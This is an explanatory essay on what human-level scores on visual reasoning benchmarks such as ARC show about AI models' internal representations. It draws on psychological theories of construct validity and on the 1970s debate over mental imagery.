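# What human-level scores on visual reasoning benchmarks show about the representations AI models use

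## What does a visual reasoning benchmark measure, and what do people infer from it?

A visual reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of picture puzzles that researchers give to AI models, and usually to people, to count how many each can solve. The puzzles require no language and very little schooling. The solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Psychologists gave people puzzles like these long before there were AI models to test, because they wanted a measure of abstract reasoning that depended as little as possible on what a person had learned.

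Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test format from the 1930s, show a grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker picks the one that completes the pattern. Psychologists treat the score as a measure of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems without relying on acquired knowledge. Bongard problems, which the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard devised in the 1960s, show six pictures on the left and six on the right. The solver has to say what the left-hand pictures have in common that the right-hand ones lack.

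The benchmark that dominates the discussion of AI models is younger. The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a collection of 1,000 puzzles on coloured grids. It now goes by the name ARC-AGI-1, since a harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. (ARC-AGI-3, which came out in 2026, consists of small games and is a different sort of test.)

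### An ARC task, worked through

An ARC task consists of a few demonstrations and a test grid. Each demonstration is a pair of grids in which a rule turns the left grid into the right one. The solver has to find that rule, apply it to the test grid and build the resulting grid from scratch, including its height and width. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) classes the tasks as visual analogies because the test grid should change as the demonstration grids did.

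In one of Chollet's examples, a red object moves towards a blue object until the two touch. A cut-down version with smaller grids has these two demonstrations:

```
⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛     ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛
🟥⬛⬛⬛🟦🟦  →  ⬛⬛⬛🟥🟦🟦
🟥⬛⬛⬛🟦🟦     ⬛⬛⬛🟥🟦🟦
⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛     ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛

⬛🟥🟥⬛     ⬛⬛⬛⬛
⬛⬛⬛⬛     ⬛⬛⬛⬛
⬛⬛⬛⬛  →  ⬛🟥🟥⬛
⬛🟦🟦⬛     ⬛🟦🟦⬛
⬛🟦🟦⬛     ⬛🟦🟦⬛
```

At the top, a red bar travels right and stops against a blue square. Below, a red bar travels down. A solver who compares them has to let go of "right" and "down" and keep "towards the blue square". Here is the test grid, as a picture and as a table of digits:

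```
⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛     0 0 0 0 0 0
🟦🟦⬛⬛⬛🟥     8 8 0 0 0 2
🟦🟦⬛⬛🟥🟥     8 8 0 0 2 2
⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛     0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The blue square is now on the left, and the red object is a corner piece of three cells. It should slide left as one piece until its lower arm meets the blue:

```
⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛
🟦🟦⬛🟥⬛⬛
🟦🟦🟥🟥⬛⬛
⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛
```

An answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet allowed three attempts at each test grid, and the later competitions allow two. The score is the share of tasks solved, with no check on what rule the solver used.

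A solver can receive the puzzle in two encodings, as a picture or as a table of digits. People work from the picture. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that models get the digits in nearly all ARC evaluations. The digits are arbitrary codes for colours (here 0 is black, 2 is red and 8 is blue). The table keeps all the information in the grid but changes what is easy to notice. In the picture, the three red cells look like one piece at a glance, whereas a solver with the table has to work out that a 2 in one row belongs with the 2s in the row beneath. The table also introduces an ordering that the picture lacks, since 8 is greater than 2.

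### Rules, representations and routes

The intended rule of this task, meaning the one its designer wanted solvers to find, is to slide the whole red object until it touches the blue one. Other rules also fit the two demonstrations. A solver might go line by line, pushing the 2s in any row or column that contains both 2s and 8s until they meet the 8s. Or it might slide whole shapes but choose which one to move by its number, always moving the shape with the lower digit towards the one with the higher digit. Both are unintended rules, because they account for the examples without using the designer's concept.

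On the test grid, the line-by-line rule breaks up the corner piece, puts one red cell one step too far left and scores zero. If the grid had contained a straight bar instead, as both demonstrations do, the same rule would have produced a perfect answer. The lower-digit rule moves the corner piece correctly and earns full marks. It would fail only if someone recoloured the puzzle so that the moving object had the higher number.

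Three terms help state exactly how such solvers differ. A representation is an internal state that carries information about a problem and that later processing uses. Information that a system holds but does not use to produce its answer is not a representation in this sense. One solver may represent the red cells as a single object with a shape and a position, another as three separate entries in a table. The level of abstraction of a rule is the degree to which its terms hold across cases. A rule about objects that touch is more abstract than a rule about "the 2s in this row", because "object" and "touch" apply to any grid, in any colours. A solution route is the sequence of representations and operations by which a system gets from the puzzle to its answer.

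Cognitive scientists also distinguish performance on a test, such as the number of grids someone gets right, from competence, the underlying general ability the test is meant to reveal. The solver with the lower-digit rule performs perfectly on the puzzle above but understands "move until contact" less well than its score suggests. The reverse happens when a solver sees the rule but draws the answer incorrectly. Beger and colleagues argue that most AI studies report only performance and assume it is a good proxy for competence. They test this assumption by comparing the rules that people and models state for simple ARC-style puzzles.

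### What Chollet built into ARC

Chollet objected that developers could get high scores on earlier benchmarks without making a system better at handling new tasks. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a system can become skilled at almost any fixed task. A fair comparison between a person and a machine would therefore have to keep both knowledge and practice roughly equal, and he designed ARC to do that.

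The tasks draw on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of notions that people seem to have from birth or soon after. They don't involve words, photographs or facts about the world. Chollet listed the notions he assumed. Those about objects are that cells that touch or share a colour belong together, that objects persist when partly covered, and that they affect one another by contact. Others concern number (counting, comparing and sorting, with quantities below about ten) and elementary geometry, such as symmetry, rotation, containment and straight lines. He also included goal-directedness, because people readily see a pair of grids as the start and end of an attempt to reach a goal, though he thought a solver might manage without it.

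To limit practice, Chollet made every ARC task unique, gave an average of 3.3 demonstrations for each, and kept 200 tasks private. He also wrote the tasks by hand because he thought that if a program generated them, a developer could work out the program and solve the tasks without reasoning. He therefore argued that ARC "enables fair general intelligence comparisons between AI systems and humans".

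The claim was stronger in 2019 than it is now. Chollet had chosen tasks for which he thought it would be hard to generate new training data artificially, but within five years the leading competition entry relied on data augmentation, training on large numbers of altered copies of existing tasks. People still attempt the puzzles without practice. Chollet also noted that overlap between tasks might allow shortcuts, that the contents of innate human knowledge remain an open question, and that nobody had yet established the test's validity, by which he meant how well a score predicts performance on anything else. Test theorists have since required more than prediction for validity.

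### Where the scores stand

When Chollet published ARC, he knew of no machine learning technique that could make headway on it. The 2024 competition offered $600,000 to any team that passed 85% on 100 private tasks, and according to Beger and colleagues the best entry reached about 54%. Its makers had further trained a language model, partly on the demonstrations of each test puzzle as it came up. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the competitions, announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, had solved 76% of a different set of 100 tasks at a low-effort setting and 88% at a high-effort one. The average person solves 64% of the public evaluation tasks, which are somewhat easier.

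Scores dropped when ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. According to IntuitionLabs, no system on the public leaderboards scored above 5% early that year, but GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54.2% by December. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that both figures only matched the top scores of earlier models.

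Competition entrants, who work under tight limits on computing, took a little longer. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page set the 2026 target at 85% of the private tasks, and four teams passed it in the results of 4 December 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet connection, according to the winning group's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The previous year's winning score was 24.03%, according to Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

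Whether these scores are "human-level" depends on which people the model is compared with. A model that scores 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 is far ahead of the average person. Chollet gave the tasks to three people with high IQs and found that at least one of them could solve each task. Their combined score was therefore 100%, which a model can match but not beat.

In September 2026, Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) described a network of 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that was trained only on ARC's coloured grids. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on a single graphics processor. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. The general-purpose language model o3 also scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort, but on a different set of tasks, so the scores are only roughly comparable.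 The small network may well represent objects, but its score doesn't show whether it does.

### From the score to the mind behind it

ARC Prize describes what its first two benchmarks measured as "passive fluid intelligence", on the page of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. That is a claim about an ability. Readers of such scores often go further and conclude something about how the model thinks, usually without writing the argument out. In full it runs:

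1. People solve these puzzles by abstraction. They see objects and relations in the grids and find a rule in those terms.
2. The model solves as many of the puzzles as people do.
3. Therefore the model uses the same abstractions as people.

The statement about people is plausible given how Chollet designed the tasks, but he had little human data in 2019, so it needs separate evidence. The statement about scores is true of the best models on ARC-AGI-1, although the people saw pictures and the models usually received digits. The inference from these statements to the conclusion needs support because it depends on an extra premise that no person or machine could reach such a score without those abstractions.

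Chollet gave the best reason to doubt a premise of that form in a passage about chess. If a person plays chess well, we can infer general intelligence, because nobody is born with the skill and people must use a general ability to acquire it. A chess program may reach the same strength without any such ability, so its play is much weaker evidence of general intelligence. With ARC, he tried to make the inference hold for machines too by making every task new. Novelty helps rule out memorised answers, but it doesn't determine which rule the solver finds when it meets a new task, as the line-by-line and lower-digit rules show.

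Chollet envisioned a solver that would search through small programs written in a special-purpose language, with the core-knowledge notions built in by hand. Objects and contact would be among the basic terms of every rule, so it would take little argument to conclude that the solver shared people's abstractions. He predicted that a system with human-level scores would be easy to work with because the knowledge it shared with people would let it understand human demonstrations and behave as people expect. He also called these predictions highly speculative and warned that unintelligent shortcuts might invalidate them. The first systems to reach human-level scores were language models working on tables of digits, and no one had built the notion of an object into them. They may have acquired it in training, but this has to be tested.

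For someone who only wants grid puzzles solved, the score is enough, and how a model solves them hardly matters. But the benefits Chollet hoped for depend on the model applying a rule to new cases as a person would. A solver that has learned to move the colour with the lower digit towards the colour with the higher digit will fail to do that once the colours are changed.

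## When is a test score evidence of the ability behind it?

Psychologists faced this question long before anyone tested a language model, because they can't observe most of what they want to measure. They have to infer anxiety or fluid intelligence from a person's answers to a questionnaire or a set of puzzles. They call the trait or ability that a test should measure its construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of that construct. Theorists still disagree about what kind of evidence is needed, so a claim about how a model represents a puzzle can meet one theorist's standard and fail another's.

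### Validity as a network of predictions

The term "construct validity" comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test makers should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, set out the theory behind the term in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

An employer who uses a block-handling test to hire workers only has to check that high scorers do better at the job. Validating a test of anxiety is harder because there is no trusted measure of anxiety to check it against. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct like anxiety gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe.

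They illustrated this with an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. But the two interpretations predict different correlations with other measures. If the test measures anxiety, its scores should also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45 in the example), the degree to which painful shocks disrupt thinking (0.55) and an established anxiety scale (0.68). If it measures ambition, they should correlate with social class and career goals, and in the example they don't. The results therefore fit the anxiety interpretation better.

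Correlations can also show roughly how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects the construct, because the square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the variation in its scores does not reflect creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative estimate of the share that does reflect creativity is between 36% and 84%. Cronbach and Meehl preferred such bounds to a verdict of "valid" or "invalid".

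They also accepted evidence other than correlations. They thought that watching people take a test was one of the best informal ways to find out what it measures. An investigator who did this with a US Navy aptitude test found that it drew on two different abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. Another kind of evidence comes from coaching. A test can still count as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but it is a poor measure if only the scores go up. By that standard, the 75-million-parameter network trained only on ARC grids is an extreme case of coaching, because it does no other tasks that could improve along with its score.

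On this account, a puzzle score could support a claim about representations only after someone had written down the laws that link the representation to behaviour. For example, a solver that represents the red corner piece as one object should do just as well when the colours change. Its mistakes should seldom break the piece apart, and it should find a ten-cell piece hardly any harder than a three-cell one. The score would then be one piece of evidence among several.

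Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validating tests, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. An AI researcher who borrows a test from psychology may therefore be using one that nobody has properly validated even for people.

### Validity as an argument about scores

Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two theorists of educational testing, made this idea central to their work. Messick's 1989 definition, quoted in Larroulet Philippi's *Valid for What?* (2021), describes validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support the "adequacy and appropriateness of inferences and actions" based on test results. So the same score can be good evidence for one conclusion and bad evidence for another.

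Kane turned this into a working method. The tester writes out every step from the test-taker's performance to the conclusion, states what each step assumes, and looks for evidence where the assumptions are most doubtful. An argument about representations would need a separate step, with its own evidence, from "the answers are right" to "the solver represents the puzzle in this form".

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, adapted this way of thinking to AI. In their framework, the evaluator first identifies whether the claim is about a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a certain linear algebra textbook, or a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. The evaluator then states the claim exactly and asks how far it is from what the test measured. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical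 Olympiad, that is much stronger evidence that it can answer the textbook questions than that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and monitoring one's own thinking.

The longer the step, the more evidence it needs, and Salaudeen and colleagues list five things to check:

- whether the test covers the relevant content;
- whether its scores agree with a trusted outside measure;
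- whether it captures the whole construct and nothing else;
- whether the result holds in other settings;
- what happens when people act on the scores.

They also argue that a benchmark can support a modest claim even when it doesn't support a more ambitious one. For example, the claim that a model will solve most new ARC-style puzzles requires little evidence beyond the score, but the claim that it sees objects in the grid requires much more.

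Makers of benchmarks seldom supply such an argument. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review, examined 445 benchmarks for language models from the proceedings of leading AI conferences. Roughly half test something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and uncontested definition of it, and only half come with a justification that they measure what they should. Some 38% reuse material from existing benchmarks or exams, so models are more likely to have seen the answers in training. Only 16% use statistical tests to compare models, so some of the reported wins may be due to chance. ARC is better than many of these in one respect, because Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

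### Validity as cause and effect

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) thought the field had overcomplicated validity. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. For example, a mercury thermometer measures temperature because heat makes mercury expand. Validity is then a fact about the world, so a test can be valid even if nobody can prove it.

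Correlation is too common to show that a test measures an ability. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), points out that if correlation were enough for measurement, everything would measure everything else to some extent. Borsboom and his co-authors therefore want researchers to study the processes by which an attribute affects the score, and to spend less effort on how it relates to other attributes.

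Applied to a puzzle score, their definition requires that the model have an internal state that encodes, say, the red cells as a single piece, and that its answers depend on that state. If an experimenter altered the state, the answers should change to match. This fits the sense of "representation" introduced earlier.

Larroulet Philippi considers two readings of how strongly the definition requires scores to depend on the attribute, and rejects both. If any causal influence is enough, then a measure of some remote effect of intelligence counts as a measure of intelligence. If scores must respond to every variation in the attribute and to nothing else, no psychological test is valid, since motivation, concentration and mood always affect scores too. He concludes that validity depends on what the researcher needs the measurement for. For example, a model might use representations of objects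 in a tenth of the ARC tasks it solves and solve the rest in some other way. Under the first reading, its score would be a valid measure of object representation, but it would be nearly useless to someone who wants to know how the model solves ARC tasks.

Even a test that met Borsboom's standard would not necessarily reveal how anyone solves it. In his dissertation, he suspects that many psychological constructs describe only differences between people. Such differences can be real and measurable without corresponding to any process within a single person. Fluid intelligence may be a construct of this kind. Two people with the same score may solve a puzzle in quite different ways, and a test that ranks people correctly would not show which way either of them used.

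### Which account suits language models?

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks, largely because he finds problems with the alternatives. He thinks the causal account requires too much, because it is unclear to him what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who look inside models for the mechanisms behind their behaviour have mostly found narrow ones, to do with facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. Messick and Kane avoid the question of whether reasoning exists inside the model, but he thinks they give little help in working out what reasoning is. A nomological network defines reasoning by its relations to other abilities, without assuming that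 there is a thing called reasoning inside the model. Networks are also easier to test on models than on people, because a researcher can easily run another benchmark on the same model.

His procedure has four steps. First, the researcher adopts a network, for which Freiesleben suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted theory of human mental abilities. In it, narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence make up broad abilities such as reasoning, and a general factor explains why people who do well in one ability tend to do well in others. Second, the researcher builds a benchmark for each narrow task and checks it. Third, the researcher combines the task scores into a reasoning score and compares it with other scores across many models. Models that reason well should also have good working memory, but their reasoning scores should be unrelated to their emotional intelligence.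 Fourth, if the results don't fit, the researcher revises the benchmarks or the theory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, though he accepts that a theory of human abilities may need changes before it fits models.

This procedure can justify saying that a model "reasons", in the sense that its scores relate to one another as a human reasoner's would, but it can't justify a claim about the model's representations. Freiesleben describes the network as translating the meaning of a capability into statistical constraints on benchmark scores. Two models that do equally well on the same benchmarks could satisfy all of those constraints even if one works with objects and the other with rows of digits.

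Freiesleben anticipates an objection of this kind from Borsboom, who wrote that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". He replies that if a causal structure exists, correlations will be among its effects, so a fit with the network is at least a necessary condition. He is right, but the condition is weak. Benchmark scores could rise together across models just because some models are larger or had better training data.

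The limitation lies in what Freiesleben puts into the network. Cronbach and Meehl had room for hypothetical internal processes, so long as the theory linked them to something observable. A researcher could add "represents the piece as one object" to the network and connect it to error patterns and the effects of recolouring. (Whether behaviour alone could ever settle which representation a solver uses is a separate problem.)

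Freiesleben's case against the causal account is also stronger for some constructs than for others. It's hard to say which state of a model would be its reasoning, but easier to say which would represent the red piece. That state would carry information about which cells belong together, and altering it would change the model's answer. The narrow mechanisms that Freiesleben lists as meagre results are much closer to this kind of representation than to reasoning in general. A network of scores may be enough to predict which models will do well on related tests. But the claim that a model solves ARC by representing objects is causal, so it needs the kind of evidence that Borsboom and colleagues demand.

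### The same test for people and for machines

Even if a study proved that ARC measures fluid intelligence in people, that wouldn't show that it does so in a language model. Psychologists don't assume that a test that works for one group of people works for another. Larroulet Philippi notes that they ask again whether a questionnaire that works in France also works in Chile. An intelligence test with written questions may work well for most adults but be worthless for people who can't read.

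The property that would permit the comparison is measurement invariance. It holds when test-takers with the same amount of the ability have the same chance of getting an item right, whichever group they belong to:

```
P(correct | ability, group) = P(correct | ability)
```

In the terms of Borsboom's dissertation, a test item is biased if groups with the same ability tend to score differently on it. Imagine a person and a model that are equally good at finding abstract rules. One puzzle requires an exact count of 23 scattered cells, which a person can easily get wrong but a model that receives the grid as a table of digits may not. Another depends on a diagonal line, which a person sees at a glance but which appears in the table as equal digits, each one place further along than the one in the row above. The first puzzle is biased in the model's favor and the second in the person's. Over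 a whole test, such biases could cancel out or add up, so a model could match a person's score without having the same ability, or have the same ability and score differently.

There are several reasons to expect bias in ARC scores. Models may have seen test items or similar ones in training, and Freiesleben points out that this makes a validity condition depend on who takes the test. Poor vision can also lower the scores of models that receive pictures. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) argues that people group cells into shapes without effort, while a model may misread the grid before it begins to reason. It adds that people and language models don't have similar built-in knowledge, which is Chollet's own condition for a fair comparison.

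Psychologists usually look for biased test items by comparing how members of two groups do on an item when their scores on the rest of the test match. This works only if the rest of the test is fair to both groups. When the groups are people and AI models, it is hard to name a set of puzzles known to be fair to both.

People and models may not even share an ability to match them on. In Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), a report on a workshop about AI testing, Salaudeen says it is possible, "perhaps even likely", that the traits behind models' behaviour differ greatly from those behind people's. When the organisers asked the experts whether they agreed with provocative statements, almost no consensus emerged on what "reasoning" means for an AI system. If "reasoning" means one thing for people and another for models, the formula above has no single ability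 to hold fixed, and comparing their scores does not compare a shared ability.

### An argument for ARC, step by step

*On the Measure of Intelligence* left the validity of ARC open, but later descriptions are more confident. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that presents the newest benchmark in the series, describes ARC-AGI-1 as a test of fluid intelligence on which no prior knowledge or learned heuristics help. In Kane's manner, the reasoning that leads from correct grids to humanlike abstraction would look like this:

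1. Scoring: the model built the right grids, so it found rules that work on them.
2. Generalisation: it would solve about the same share of other tasks of this kind.
3. Extrapolation: success on such tasks reflects fluid intelligence, so the model is good at finding abstract rules in unfamiliar material.
4. Explanation: people find these rules by representing objects and relations, so the model does too.

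A high score is good evidence that a solver has found rules that work, because a solver that has to build a whole grid cell by cell has almost no chance of guessing it. The score alone is not enough to conclude that those rules are the intended ones.

Whether a score generalises to other tasks is partly a statistical question. OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of 100 tasks, a score with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way if the tasks are a random sample from a well-defined pool. Since every ARC task is unique, it isn't obvious which other tasks belong to that pool, or whether it includes the more complex tasks of ARC-AGI-2, on which models at first scored far lower.

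The evidence for extrapolating from ARC scores to fluid intelligence is weaker. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that more than 400 untrained people helped calibrate ARC-AGI-2, and that an average task takes people about 30 seconds in the first ARC set and 300 seconds in the second. These figures show that people can do the tasks and roughly how hard they find them, but not that the people who do well have high fluid intelligence. Arkoudas and Batzoglou know of no evidence that ARC scores correlate with fluid intelligence or with the general factor. Such evidence exists for Raven's matrices, which ARC resembles, but an ARC solver has to construct the answer instead of picking it from a list and has many more possible rules to search through, so different abilities may decide who does well. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also observe that many of the best ARC systems search through small programs in Python or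 a special-purpose language, with the help of a model trained on vast amounts of code. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that no prior knowledge helps.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also object to the content of the tasks. Psychologists distinguish perceptual abstraction, such as recognising that two different shapes are both triangles, from conceptual abstraction, such as understanding that a thermometer, a clock and a yardstick are all measuring instruments. Arkoudas and Batzoglou place ARC between the two, much closer to the first. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory divides fluid reasoning into deductive reasoning (tested mainly with words), quantitative reasoning and inductive reasoning (often tested with figures), and they argue that ARC tests only the last. High scores should therefore not count as evidence of a general ability to think abstractly. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which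 introduces a benchmark based on detective stories, likewise questions whether success on such narrow tasks carries over to broader reasoning. *GIM* (2026) grants that ARC rigorously separates fluid reasoning from acquired knowledge, but considers this a drawback too, because intellectual performance in real life depends on using both together.

All three papers promote their own benchmarks, so there is a conflict of interest in their objection that ARC is too narrow. Still, the objection is a good one against the name "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus" and against any claim about abstraction in general. Some psychologists similarly consider Raven's matrices too limited to use as the only measure of general intelligence. The objection is weaker against claims about the puzzles themselves. "Slide the piece until it touches the other one" is an abstract rule even though a person can grasp it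 by looking. And even if people use perceptual abstraction to solve a task, a model that receives only digits may use something else.

The explanation step is the weakest. Researchers could repair much of the extrapolation step, at least for people, by giving several hundred of them ARC along with a range of verbal, numerical and figural reasoning tests. That study wouldn't strengthen the explanation step, which applies a fact about how people solve the tasks to a system with a different structure, different training and usually a different encoding of the puzzle. Only evidence about how the model itself solves the tasks could support that step.

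The explanation step doesn't depend on the step before it. The small network trained only on ARC grids may represent objects, though few people would credit it with fluid intelligence. A general-purpose model with far wider abilities may solve the same task by doing arithmetic on row and column numbers.

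## Can right and wrong answers alone identify a representation?

In the 1970s psychologists debated a similar question about people. Someone who imagines a letter R lying on its side usually reports something like seeing it, but psychologists disagreed about the form in which the mind holds the letter at that moment. Kosslyn, in *On the Ontological Status of Visual Mental Images*, compared images to a display on a cathode-ray tube and argued that they are a distinct kind of representation in human memory, with a function of their own. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had attacked the idea of pictures in the mind in 1973. He thought the mind holds propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false, about what parts a thing has and how they relate. A person might then feel they are looking at a picture although the mind stores nothing picture-like. The two camps never settled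 the matter. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, still complained that the picture view was nearly universal among people who study imagery.

John Anderson had himself proposed a propositional theory of memory, but in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), he concluded that the arguments on both sides failed for the same reason. A representation predicts no behaviour until a theorist adds the processes that work on it, so an experiment can only test the two together. Theorists who start from different representations can adjust the processes until their theories predict the same behaviour.

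Kosslyn and Pomerantz had argued that some computations are easier on images. They wrote that a map quickly shows whether three cities lie on a straight line, while a chart of distances is better for finding the total length of a flight with a stopover. Anderson answered that someone with the chart can check whether two of the three distances add up to the third, and someone with the map can measure the flight with a marked piece of string. Who has the easier job depends on the methods each person can use.

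### How to build a mimic

Anderson divided a theory into a form of representation and three kinds of process. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal state. Transformation, T, turns one internal state into another. Decoding, D, turns an internal state into a response. In the simplest case, the theory's predicted response to S is D(T(E(S))).

Suppose that a rival theorist prefers a different form of representation, with its own encoding E\*. Anderson proved that the rival can find processes T\* and D\* that yield the same responses, on a condition he called preservation of internal distinctions. There must be a translation, f, from the states of the original theory to the states of the rival one. It must never give two different states the same translation, and it must be possible to compute its reverse, f⁻¹. Applied to the rival's encoding of any stimulus, the reverse must give back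 the original encoding:

```
f⁻¹(E*(S)) = E(S)    for every stimulus S
```

The rival's processes follow from this. To transform a state, translate it back into the original form, apply T, and translate the result forward again. To produce a response, translate back and apply D:

```
T*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))
D*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

D*(T*(E*(S))) = D(f⁻¹(f(T(f⁻¹(E*(S))))))
              = D(T(f⁻¹(E*(S))))
              = D(T(E(S)))
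```

The mimic goes through the same steps as the original, one for one, so it can match response times as well as responses. This depends on Anderson's assumption that the mimic can do its extra translating fast enough to keep pace. He thought the assumption was harmless because nobody knew enough about the brain to rule it out.

The condition does exclude some rival representations. Anderson noted that a chart of distances between cities, unlike a map, doesn't record which way is north. Someone who had memorised only the chart could not work out which of two cities lies further north, whatever processes they applied to it.

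He applied the construction to an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. They take longer the further the letter is tilted. In his picture-like theory, the mind holds the letter as a matrix of 1s and 0s that record which squares are filled. It rotates the matrix in small steps until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored copy. In his propositional theory, the mind holds a list of statements: the letter R consists of six line segments, each segment has a certain length, the segments meet at certain angles, and the whole letter is tilted by a certain angle.

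The propositional mind can turn a letter without drawing anything. Turning the letter changes only the angle of orientation in the mind's list, so the mind can adjust that number a little at each step. Taken literally, the recipe for T\* would instead have the mind draw the matrix from its list, turn it and describe it again, and a sceptic could fairly object that such a mind contains a picture. But the recipe only proves that some suitable process exists, and adjusting the angle is a simpler one.

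Kosslyn and Pomerantz argued that a mind that represents objects with propositions should find a half turn especially easy, because it only has to swap terms such as "left" and "right". Anderson replied that a computer can rotate a matrix by 180 degrees as quickly as by 10. Both the propositional theory and the imagery theory have to add the assumption that mental rotation happens in small steps, and this assumption is equally arbitrary in each.

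The ARC-style puzzle with the red corner piece can also be solved with different representations and procedures. One solver represents the piece as an object and slides it until it touches the blue square. Another works on the table of digits and never groups the red cells. In each row or column that contains both 2s and 8s, it counts the 0s between them, then moves every 2 by the smallest count. In the test grid the counts are 3 and 2, so every 2 moves two places to the left and the corner piece reaches the blue square intact. This least-gap rule also gives the right answer on both demonstrations.

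### What could narrow the choice

Pylyshyn replied to Anderson in 1979 and returned to the argument in *Rules and Representations* (Pylyshyn, 1988). There he called two theories weakly equivalent if they describe different mechanisms that produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Strong equivalence also requires them to agree on how the mind arrives at those outputs. He imagined two theories that predict the same response times. The first calculates the times from an equation, while in the second each time corresponds to the number of operations the mind performs. He argued that psychologists would prefer the second because they treat response time as a sign of how much processing took place. He also denied that a claim is empty just because nobody yet knows how to test it.

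This is a good argument against a theory that adds its timings by hand. It is weaker against Anderson's mimic, which performs as many steps as the original and in the same order. A benchmark score contains no timings, so it can show at most weak equivalence, and only on the items in the test.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that Anderson's theorem did not support the conclusions Anderson drew from it. He listed five fallacies, including the assumptions that a reversible translation connects the states of rival theories and that a propositional model deserves as much credence as an image model once it can account for the same data. He maintained that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

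The point about translation is the most damaging, because solvers often fail to keep or use all the information they receive. The line-by-line solver, for example, ignores which rows belong to the same piece. Its answers therefore differ from those of a solver that moves whole objects, and the theorem doesn't rule out telling the two apart by their behaviour. Anderson's result still holds for theories that keep the same distinctions and differ only in notation.

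Even in such cases, Anderson saw some hope of identifying the representation, and he considered three further kinds of evidence. One was brain data, which could in principle decide the matter but did not at the time. Studies had found that the right half of the brain is better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones, but Anderson pointed out that the halves might use different procedures on information stored in the same form.

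The simpler hypothesis is that words and pictures share a single code, because one set of laws would cover both. That hypothesis would become hard to believe if experiments kept finding different laws for words and pictures.

Thinking about efficiency led him to the opposite conclusion. The programming language INTERLISP had separate structures for lists, arrays and strings of text, because storing everything as lists made programs slow. A mind that handles several kinds of information might have separate codes for the same reason.

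The mimic can match any response times, but to do so it may have to run the same operation quickly on pictures and slowly on words, which counts against it. Anderson expected timing evidence to show at best how many codes there are, not whether any of them is a picture.

He answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). In his later book, *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), he largely avoids the problem by predicting what people do from what would be optimal in their surroundings, without a detailed account of what is inside the head. Researchers have less need to avoid the problem with an AI model, because they can record and alter its internal states.

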